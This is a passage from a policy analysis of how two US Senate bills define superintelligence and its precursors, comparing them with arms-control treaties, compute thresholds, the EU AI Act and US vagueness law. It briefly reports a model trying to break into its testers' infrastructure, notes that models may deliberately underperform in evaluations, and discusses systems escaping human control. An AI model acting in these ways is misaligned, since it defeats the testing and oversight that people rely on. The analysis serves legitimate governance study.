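In the 1980s the United States produced artillery shells that held two chemicals in separate containers. The chemicals formed a nerve agent only after the shell was fired. A treaty that covered only finished nerve agents would have left out both chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prevents this by covering toxic chemicals, the precursors used to make them, and the munitions "together or separately".

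A developer could similarly divide an AI system into ten specialised models that each match people in one domain. None of the models would match people in "most" domains, but the group would. The U.S. Senate bill's definition of superintelligence could probably cover the group, because it applies to "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines broadly as a technology. But the bill's duties apply to a "particular model, program, or tool" that took enough compute to train. A court could treat the software that coordinates the ten models as one program, but a programmer may have written that software without training anything.

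A law that covers teams of AI agents also needs to specify which humans they are compared with. A large company outperforms any individual in most domains because it employs chemists, lawyers and translators. If the law compares a team of agents with one person, a group of competent specialist agents could count as superintelligence. If it compares 10,000 agents with an organisation of 10,000 people, hardly any team would qualify. S. 2938 refers only to "human cognitive performance".

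### Present behaviour or potential?

The SALT II arms treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, limited heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had tanker aircraft built to a bomber's design, which it might have converted into bombers. The treaty excluded such aircraft if they had "functionally related observable differences" from bombers, meaning visible features that showed they could not do a bomber's job. Each side could look for these features in satellite photographs.

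If a law covers only what a system does today, a developer can avoid it by training the system to refuse dangerous requests or by selling it without tools. Customers can then reverse that training or add the tools themselves. But a law that covers anything a system might become would apply to almost every system. The Senate bill S. 2938 takes a middle position by including systems that can be "easily" modified to meet its definition.

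The phrase "could lead to" in S. 5493 is even broader, because it also covers the abilities of later systems. A tester who tried every possible modification of a program that designs AI would still have to predict what researchers would do with the program's results and how many further discoveries they would need.

### Design purpose or actual function?

Chlorine can be used to purify drinking water or to kill soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore exempts toxic chemicals intended for peaceful purposes, but only if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Because of this condition, inspectors don't have to rely entirely on the owner's stated intentions. A waterworks can store chlorine, for example, but the exemption would not cover a stock of chlorine-filled shells.

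AI developers can also state a peaceful purpose for a system that has other uses. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing their company's drug-discovery software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including a known nerve agent. Nobody made any of the molecules, and making them would have been a separate obstacle. A definition based on design purpose would exclude the original software as a medical tool, while one based on function might include it, depending on how much the proposals would help someone who wanted a weapon.

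S. 2938 also refers to purpose in its general definition of AI, which covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A developer could argue that a system pursuing its own goals is not "artificial intelligence" under the bill, and so cannot be artificial superintelligence either. A court would probably reject this argument, since the same system could usually pursue objectives that people gave it. But the phrase creates a needless risk in a definition concerned with loss of control. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development removed "human-defined" from its influential definition of AI in 2023, and now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives".

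### Building, keeping or releasing?

The CCW's 1996 protocol prohibits using undetectable anti-personnel mines, but an army may still make and store them. The Mine Ban Treaty also prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. It exempts the minimum number a country needs to train people to find and clear them.

S. 2938 counts a system as deployed only once it is available "outside the custody of the developer". Most customers use AI through the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A developer could therefore argue that the system never leaves its custody and so is never deployed. This reading would exempt most commercial AI, so a court would probably ask instead whether anyone outside the company had access. Even under that test, a company could avoid deploying a system by using it internally, for example to design drugs or trade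 shares, and selling only the results.

A ban on possession, as in S. 5493, closes this gap, but it would also prevent a government institute from testing whether a model helps people design weapons, because the institute needs access to the model to test it. Lawmakers would need to make an exception for testers, like the one for deminers, and limit who qualifies.

A ban on developing systems with certain abilities is also hard to apply. An engineer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins but may discover its abilities only afterwards, when the company has already developed the system. Whether the company was reckless would depend on how well anyone could have predicted those abilities, so forecasts from smaller models would become important evidence in court.

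### Who has to prove what?

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer and kept poor records, so it could not later prove to inspectors that they were gone. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because they claimed Iraq still had such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. A rule that requires an owner to prove it no longer has something can therefore produce a false alarm.

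The burden of proof matters for AI because tests often leave it uncertain whether a system meets a definition. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that it does. A regulator who had to show that this was more likely than not would succeed, but a prosecutor who had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt would fail. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that its system was outside the definition, even a system with only a 20% chance of meeting it would stay off the market.

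In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) recommends alternative wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Under this wording, developers could continue to build narrow tools, and systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cybersecurity and autonomy. They could build more capable systems only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they had enough alignment, control and oversight.

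This avoids having to prove that a powerful system lacks some ability, but the exemption still depends on measurement. The frontier moves, so a system at the frontier in January could be well below it by December. "High assurance" of control may also be impossible to provide with current methods, in which case the rule would act as a ban until the methods improved, which supporters of a pause might welcome.

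### Five systems under both bills

The table applies the ordinary meaning of the words to five kinds of AI system. The precursor column uses journalists' descriptions of the six traits.

| System | Superintelligence under S. 2938? | Superintelligence under S. 5493? | Precursor under S. 5493? | Measurement that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier model with its usual tools | Unclear | Probably not | Almost certainly | Comparison with people across a fixed list of domains |
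| Team of agents built on that model | Unclear, but closer | Unclear | Almost certainly | The same comparison for the whole team |
| Leading open-weight model | Unclear | Probably not | Probably | Its abilities after a fixed budget of modification |
| Protein-structure model | No | No | Unclear | A trial of how much it helps biologists |
| Automated AI research pipeline | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it does most of the work | The share of research it does without people |

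According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If AGI means matching people at most work, a system that qualifies would meet the breadth criterion in S. 2938 but not the stricter one in S. 5493. Brockman's statement is an opinion, not a test result, and tests of breadth give widely different results. It is easier to argue that leading models have the other two characteristics in S. 2938, because they can do a week of software work and write new tools for themselves.

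The precursor clause leaves much less doubt. AISI's testers have seen a model try to break into their own infrastructure, which is close to the trait of circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. A developer could dispute one trait, but would have to successfully dispute all six to keep a system outside the definition.

A team of AI agents can run for longer and cover more domains than one agent, so it comes closer to meeting both definitions of superintelligence. Most breadth tests score one agent at a time, so the main unknown is how well the whole team performs. Nobody can directly test the other criterion in S. 5493, the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Testers could only examine component skills, such as the system's ability to copy itself to other computers, and estimate how those skills would combine.

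An open-weight model could fall outside the definition in S. 2938 when its developer publishes it, but meet the definition after a customer adds tools and further training. Testing the model after a set amount of modification, such as 20 working days and $50,000, would narrow the dispute over whether it meets the definition. Under S. 5493, anyone who had downloaded a model with a precursor trait, including a student who used it to summarise articles, might possess a prohibited system.

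A protein-structure model predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and biologists use it to study diseases and design drugs. It works in one domain and pursues no broad objectives, so it isn't a superintelligence under either bill. Whether it gives "uplift" to the design of biological weapons depends on how much it helps. Testers could give two groups of biologists a similar but harmless design problem and let only one group use the model. They would still need a threshold for how much help counts as uplift, because a textbook also helps a little.

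A research pipeline is software that proposes changes to an AI model, runs the experiments and keeps the changes that work. It is too narrow to meet the definition in S. 2938, but it is the clearest example of the first precursor trait in S. 5493, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Simpler tools are harder to classify. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described a neural network that designed other neural networks, trying 12,800 designs in one experiment. The network automated one step of AI research while people did the rest. If one step is enough, S. 5493 would cover software that universities have used for years.

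### Is the breadth of S. 5493 a mistake?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that S. 5493 bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Schlangen adds that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models have two of the traits the bill lists, hacking and automating AI research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems people already use.

A press release doesn't determine what a statute means, and a court would start with the text. But the statement makes it hard for the sponsors to argue that the clause covers only future systems. It also makes the bill's approval process harder to understand. If every leading model has a prohibited trait, the new department could approve one only after its developer removed the trait. Removing the ability to hack might also weaken the model's ability to find and repair security flaws.

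Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime advocate of AI regulation, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But he considers a permanent, one-country ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". Tests of breadth disagree widely, which supports his point about benchmarking. Marcus also fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules. A very broad ban would make that easier, because officials could choose which of many violators to prosecute. He wrote on 3 September, before the sponsors introduced the bill, so his objections concern the announced ban on superintelligence, not the precursor clause.

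Supporters reply that the alternative is to wait until the danger is obvious. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, according to Roll Call. He considers it irresponsible to let industry leaders continue if they admit they are losing control. Casar cited the ban on precursor traits as a strength of the bill. He said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He also said that no other industry relies on companies' voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

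Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, considered an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. These statements support the aim of stopping superintelligence more than they support the particular list of traits, which neither employee discusses.

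A broad definition is easiest to justify when a narrow one would take effect too late. A government could enforce a ban limited to finished superintelligence with certainty only after someone had built one, when the system might be able to resist. A ban on precursors would let the government act earlier. In the example of 1,000 systems, the broad rule wrongly flags about 28 harmless systems for every dangerous one it finds. Someone who expects a single missed system to cause a pandemic could reasonably accept that ratio, but it is harder to accept if each false alarm could put an engineer in prison.

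Lawmakers can attach lighter consequences to precursor traits, which would keep the early warning and reduce the harm from false alarms. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, from a campaign group that opposes superintelligence, would prohibit superintelligent AI but "monitor and restrict" its precursors. Under such a rule, a positive test could lead to closer inspection, and the regulator could reserve criminal penalties for developers that hid results or ignored an order to stop. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach".

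### Where the weapons comparison fails

The weapons talks are a good guide to the effects of "and", "or" and "designed to" in a definition, and to how governments and companies exploit those words, but a poorer guide to proving that a system meets the definition. A single flight on a test range can show that a drone is able to find, select and attack a target while its operator does nothing, but no single demonstration can show that an AI system matches people across most domains. Even 1,000 successful tasks would not show what the system can do in the domains that nobody tested.

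A weapon usually has a fixed purpose and design, so inspectors can test a few examples and apply the result to the rest. An AI model has no single purpose, and two companies with identical copies can turn them into systems with very different abilities.

The comparison works better for some AI criteria than for others. A model that breaks out of a restricted computer shows that ability in one event, much as the drone did, and a log can record it. Several of the precursor traits in S. 5493 can be shown in the same way. They are easier to prove than superintelligence, but each also covers many systems that will never come close to superintelligence.

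## Can the law rely on something other than capability tests?

The two main alternatives to testing what an AI system can do are measuring the computation used to train it and letting a named body decide whether the law covers it. California, New York and the European Union already use training compute, which a company can estimate before it starts training. Compute is useful for choosing which developers to examine, but it is a poor measure of danger because a small new model can be as capable as a much larger old one. A named body can correct the errors of a fixed compute threshold, but it still needs a description of what to look for.

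### How to count training compute

A developer can calculate the number of training operations from the model or from the hardware. The first method uses a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each unit of training text. The second multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the training time. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and pass 10^26 on day 145.

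Training compute is easy to calculate once the law specifies what to count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while counting only those in use gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The lower figure is correct because idle parameters involve no arithmetic.

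Later training can also push a model over a threshold. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), counts any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds after the original run. Senate bill S. 2938 doesn't mention fine-tuning. It defines "computing power" to include resources used to "deploy, and run" AI, but the words "was trained using" should keep everyday use of a system out of the total. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, and accept estimates within 30%.

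| Text | Threshold (operations) | Other conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | The developer may argue for an exception | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports |
| S. 5493 | 10^25 | None reported | Pause on development |
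| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Aimed at large developers | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| U.S. House of Representatives draft | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million | Transparency duties and outside audits |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | None | Government testing |

California's law took effect in January 2026. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and recommend updates. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

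The revenue conditions protect small companies, but they can also exempt well-funded developers with little revenue. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion with no product to sell. A laboratory like that could train a model with 10^27 operations and still fall outside the House draft, which excludes any developer whose group earned $50 million or less in the previous year. California's law would still impose some duties on it, because revenue affects only the extra duties that law places on large developers.

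### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which it describes as having "significant generality" and competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks. This description is as open to interpretation as "most domains or tasks" in S. 2938. The Commission's guidelines replace it with two criteria that are easier to check. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it produces one of the outputs in the table. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

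The guidelines treat these facts as signs of generality, not proof. A model that only transcribes speech can use 10^24 operations and produce text, but it falls outside the definition because its task is too narrow. A chess program also falls outside, however much compute it uses, because it produces none of the listed outputs. The proxy makes it possible to decide easy cases with little effort, but the rest still require judgement.

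Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or a third of the relevant threshold if the company can't find out the original figure. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The extra training is 22% of the original, so the second company does not become a provider in the EU. Under the House draft, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 might make the second company the developer of a "frontier model", depending on whether "the original training run" includes another company's work.

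### Why regulators like compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for legal thresholds based on training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models have greater potential for harm. Developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, so legal duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. Outsiders can check the amount against chip purchases and cloud records. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without the law having to name them.

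Training compute has another advantage over capability tests as a legal criterion. A model may underperform in an evaluation, deliberately or because the testers gave it poor tools, but neither changes how many operations its training took. An engineer who has to obey the law can also use a spreadsheet to work out whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, which nobody can do for a definition like "matches people across most domains".

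Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, and not to determine which precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. This disagreement matters less for a filter than for a ban, because a filter can work even if compute is only loosely related to risk, provided that few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

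### How a capable model can stay below a threshold

**Distillation** means training one model on the output of a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. The distilled model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved 47%.

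If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the extra training took about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is about 0.1% of the computation Alibaba used to train the original model, far below the EU's one-third threshold. Generating the examples took even less. A law would have to count the stronger model's own training too in order to capture its contribution. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model would have cost far less.

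**Computation during use** is a larger problem for a law about what systems can do. When AISI raised the token budget in its cybersecurity tests, leading models' time horizon increased about sevenfold with no further training. A threshold on training compute would miss that change. Adding computation during use to the total wouldn't help much. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a run of 50 million tokens takes roughly 10^19 operations. Ten thousand such runs take 10^23, a thousandth of a 10^26 threshold. But if a chatbot used the same model to answer a billion questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each, it would pass 10^26 in about 500 days simply because so many people used it. A law would need a separate limit on computation per task.

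Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Over the seven years of the programme in S. 2938, the compute needed would fall about 1,400-fold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though GPT-5 was more capable.

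**Specialised models** can be hazardous with little compute. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, is a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. That works out at about 2 × 10^24 operations, below every threshold in the table except the EU's 10^23. Evo 2 can design DNA sequences, and its developers excluded all viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data as a precaution. A law could set a lower threshold for biological models, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did at 10^23, but it would have to name the field in advance.

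Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, about two years after the first such model. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. They also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year and keep a regulator's workload steady. But a developer could no longer be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold. Models with an ability that was dangerous last year would also become exempt, even though the ability was still as dangerous.

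### Who can change the threshold or add a model?

A number that dates this quickly needs somebody to update it. S. 2938 seems to allow for this. The plan that the Secretary of Energy must send Congress has to "account for ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency" and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. But the Secretary can't replace the 10^26 threshold without Congress's approval.

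The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, level of autonomy, available tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

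Designation deals with DeepSeek-V3 better than any fixed number could. At 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the model is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but the Commission could still designate it for its abilities or reach. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. The annex doesn't state how much weight each factor carries, so a company near the threshold can't confidently predict the decision.

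S. 5493 would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which Sanders and Casar described as having "model review processes". Developers would need its approval before each release, so officials could judge whether a particular system is safe enough without first placing it in a category. But the statute itself would define superintelligence and its precursors. Even if the department considered a trait in those definitions harmless, possessing any system that displayed it would still be banned unless the courts read the definition narrowly.

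Officials with discretion may also favour a national champion or punish a company that has criticised the government. Requiring Congress's approval guards against this but makes the law slow. The EU combines written factors, published reasons and a right to reassessment. This is a reasonable compromise for regulatory duties, because a wrongly designated company loses money and time, and the Commission can reverse the designation.

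### What became of the AGI clause?

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, wrote a capability threshold into their contract and later dropped it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the same gaps as the breadth criterion in S. 2938.

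In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than capabilities, but they are a poor sign of general intelligence. A very good advertising system might earn that much, while a system that equalled people at every task might earn little if competitors gave similar systems away. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could still have disputed a profit forecast.

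In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032 either way. The panel reduced a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. But the announcement didn't name the panel's members or the test they would apply, and the panel had no role until OpenAI made a declaration.

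The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

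Microsoft and OpenAI, both well advised, thus replaced a judgement about capability with dates and a sum of money. Each could decide how much certainty mattered to it and bargain accordingly. Legislators can't do the same, because a ban that began on a fixed date would have no connection to how dangerous systems were by then. But the October agreement contained one measurable safeguard that a law could copy. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

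### Precise rules or open standards?

Lawyers call a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains that a rule costs more to write, because legislators must work out the answer in advance, while a standard costs more to apply, because people need advice about what it means and a court has to decide afterwards. Rules are therefore better value for situations that recur often. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and each new generation differs from the last, which favours standards.

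Jonas Schuett's *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) tests definitions of AI against the requirements for a legal definition, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett finds that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the most important of these requirements, and recommends that laws instead name the sources of the risk they aim to reduce, such as a technique, a use like facial recognition, or a particular capability. The precursor list in S. 5493 partly follows this advice, since hacking and help with weapons are specific risks. But the list isn't precise enough, because the bill doesn't state how much deception or acceleration qualifies.

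In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that nobody has produced a decent definition of a robot or of AI, and that laws aimed at one kind of machine have accidentally covered others. They would regulate behaviour rather than things where possible. Where a law must single out a kind of machine, they prefer courts to decide case by case. If a definition is unavoidable, they want it to be short-lived and written by regulators, who can revise it more easily than legislators can.

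This advice works for a spam bot, because the harm is small and a court can punish the company after the spam arrives. It works much less well for the risks that motivate the superintelligence bills, because a court might act too late against a system that had escaped human control. Casey and Lemley's preference for temporary definitions written by regulators still applies, and it counts against the approval procedure in S. 2938.

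American drug law combines a rule with a standard. It lists banned substances by name, which gives clear notice but lets a chemist avoid the ban by altering a molecule. Since 1986 it has also covered unlisted substances that are "substantially similar" to certain listed ones, if they are intended for human consumption. An AI developer can similarly avoid a threshold of 10^26 training operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25. A similar clause for AI could cover models below the threshold that are as capable as those above it, though a regulator would need capability tests to enforce it.

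The House draft also combines the two approaches. It uses a precise number to decide which models count, but holds a developer's precautions to an open standard, under which a model's expected benefits must "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The draft defines catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, by listed routes such as a model evading its developer's control. Its definitions give no way to compare the benefit of a new medicine with a small chance of 50 deaths, so two auditors might well reach different conclusions.

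### Why criminal penalties need more precise wording

In the United States, a criminal law is unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties because the consequences are less severe, as it explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). It added that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act. A company that files a safety report unnecessarily wastes only some staff time, but an engineer who wrongly concludes that a system is legal could go to prison for years under a criminal law.

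The words "could lead to" in S. 5493 look vulnerable after *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The law in that case lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then estimate how risky it was. The Court struck down that wording because it left both the estimate and the required amount of risk too uncertain. Deciding whether a trait could lead to superintelligence also means estimating the risk of something imagined, a future invention.

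The government would have a serious reply, because the Court in *Johnson* did not question laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a prosecutor under S. 5493 would deal with a real system and a listed trait. Executives have also gone to prison under the very general wording of American antitrust law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court accepted that people must sometimes judge a matter of degree correctly or be punished. A court could also save the clause by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in 2010 when it limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks.

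A requirement that the defendant knew of the risk also helps, because it protects people who had no warning. It helps less when the legal line itself is unclear. An executive may know exactly how much a model speeds up research and still not know whether that counts as "greatly". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) considers it debatable whether METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled would meet that standard under the bill. The pause in S. 5493 is much less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because a developer can calculate whether a training run will reach 10^25 operations.

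### Combining compute, tests and judgement

A law can use a compute threshold to choose which systems to test, then base legal consequences on the test results. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, ten of which met the definition, testing all of them for any of six traits wrongly flagged about 262. If a compute threshold left only 50 systems to test, including nine of the ten, the same tests would wrongly flag about 11 and correctly flag about eight instead of nine. This reduction in false alarms depends on developers not deliberately building below the threshold.

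S. 2938 provides for testing, but a bad result triggers no automatic duty. The plan for permanent oversight could add such duties, since it must recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test data.

The House draft relies on auditors instead. Licensed independent organisations would check each developer's compliance and judge whether its precautions are adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains that the draft would also formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. The centre would evaluate American and foreign systems and check how well existing metrics work, using auditors' reports, public information and information that companies volunteer. S. 2938 gives the Secretary of Energy more power, because developers must supply code and weights on request. The House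 draft solves one problem with possession bans like the one in S. 5493, because its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model to assess it.

The most defensible filter would require developers to notify the regulator before training any model above a published compute threshold, and would let the regulator add a model below the threshold if incident reports, benchmark results or customers' experience suggested similar abilities. The regulator would revise the threshold each year without new legislation. Notification takes little effort, so a low threshold would do little harm.

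Tests would then determine which covered systems need stronger precautions. A negative result shows only that testers didn't find the capability with a stated amount of effort, so it should postpone those precautions for a fixed period, not remove them permanently. A result close to the threshold would go to the named body, which could consider evidence from everyday use and publish its reasons.

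Criminal penalties could apply only after a developer disobeys an order about a specific system. Drug law again offers a precedent. The US Attorney General can issue an order temporarily banning a new substance to avoid an imminent hazard, and making or selling it then becomes a crime. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). If an order names a system, its developer knows what the law forbids, even if the evidence behind the order needed expert judgement. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to decide before release.
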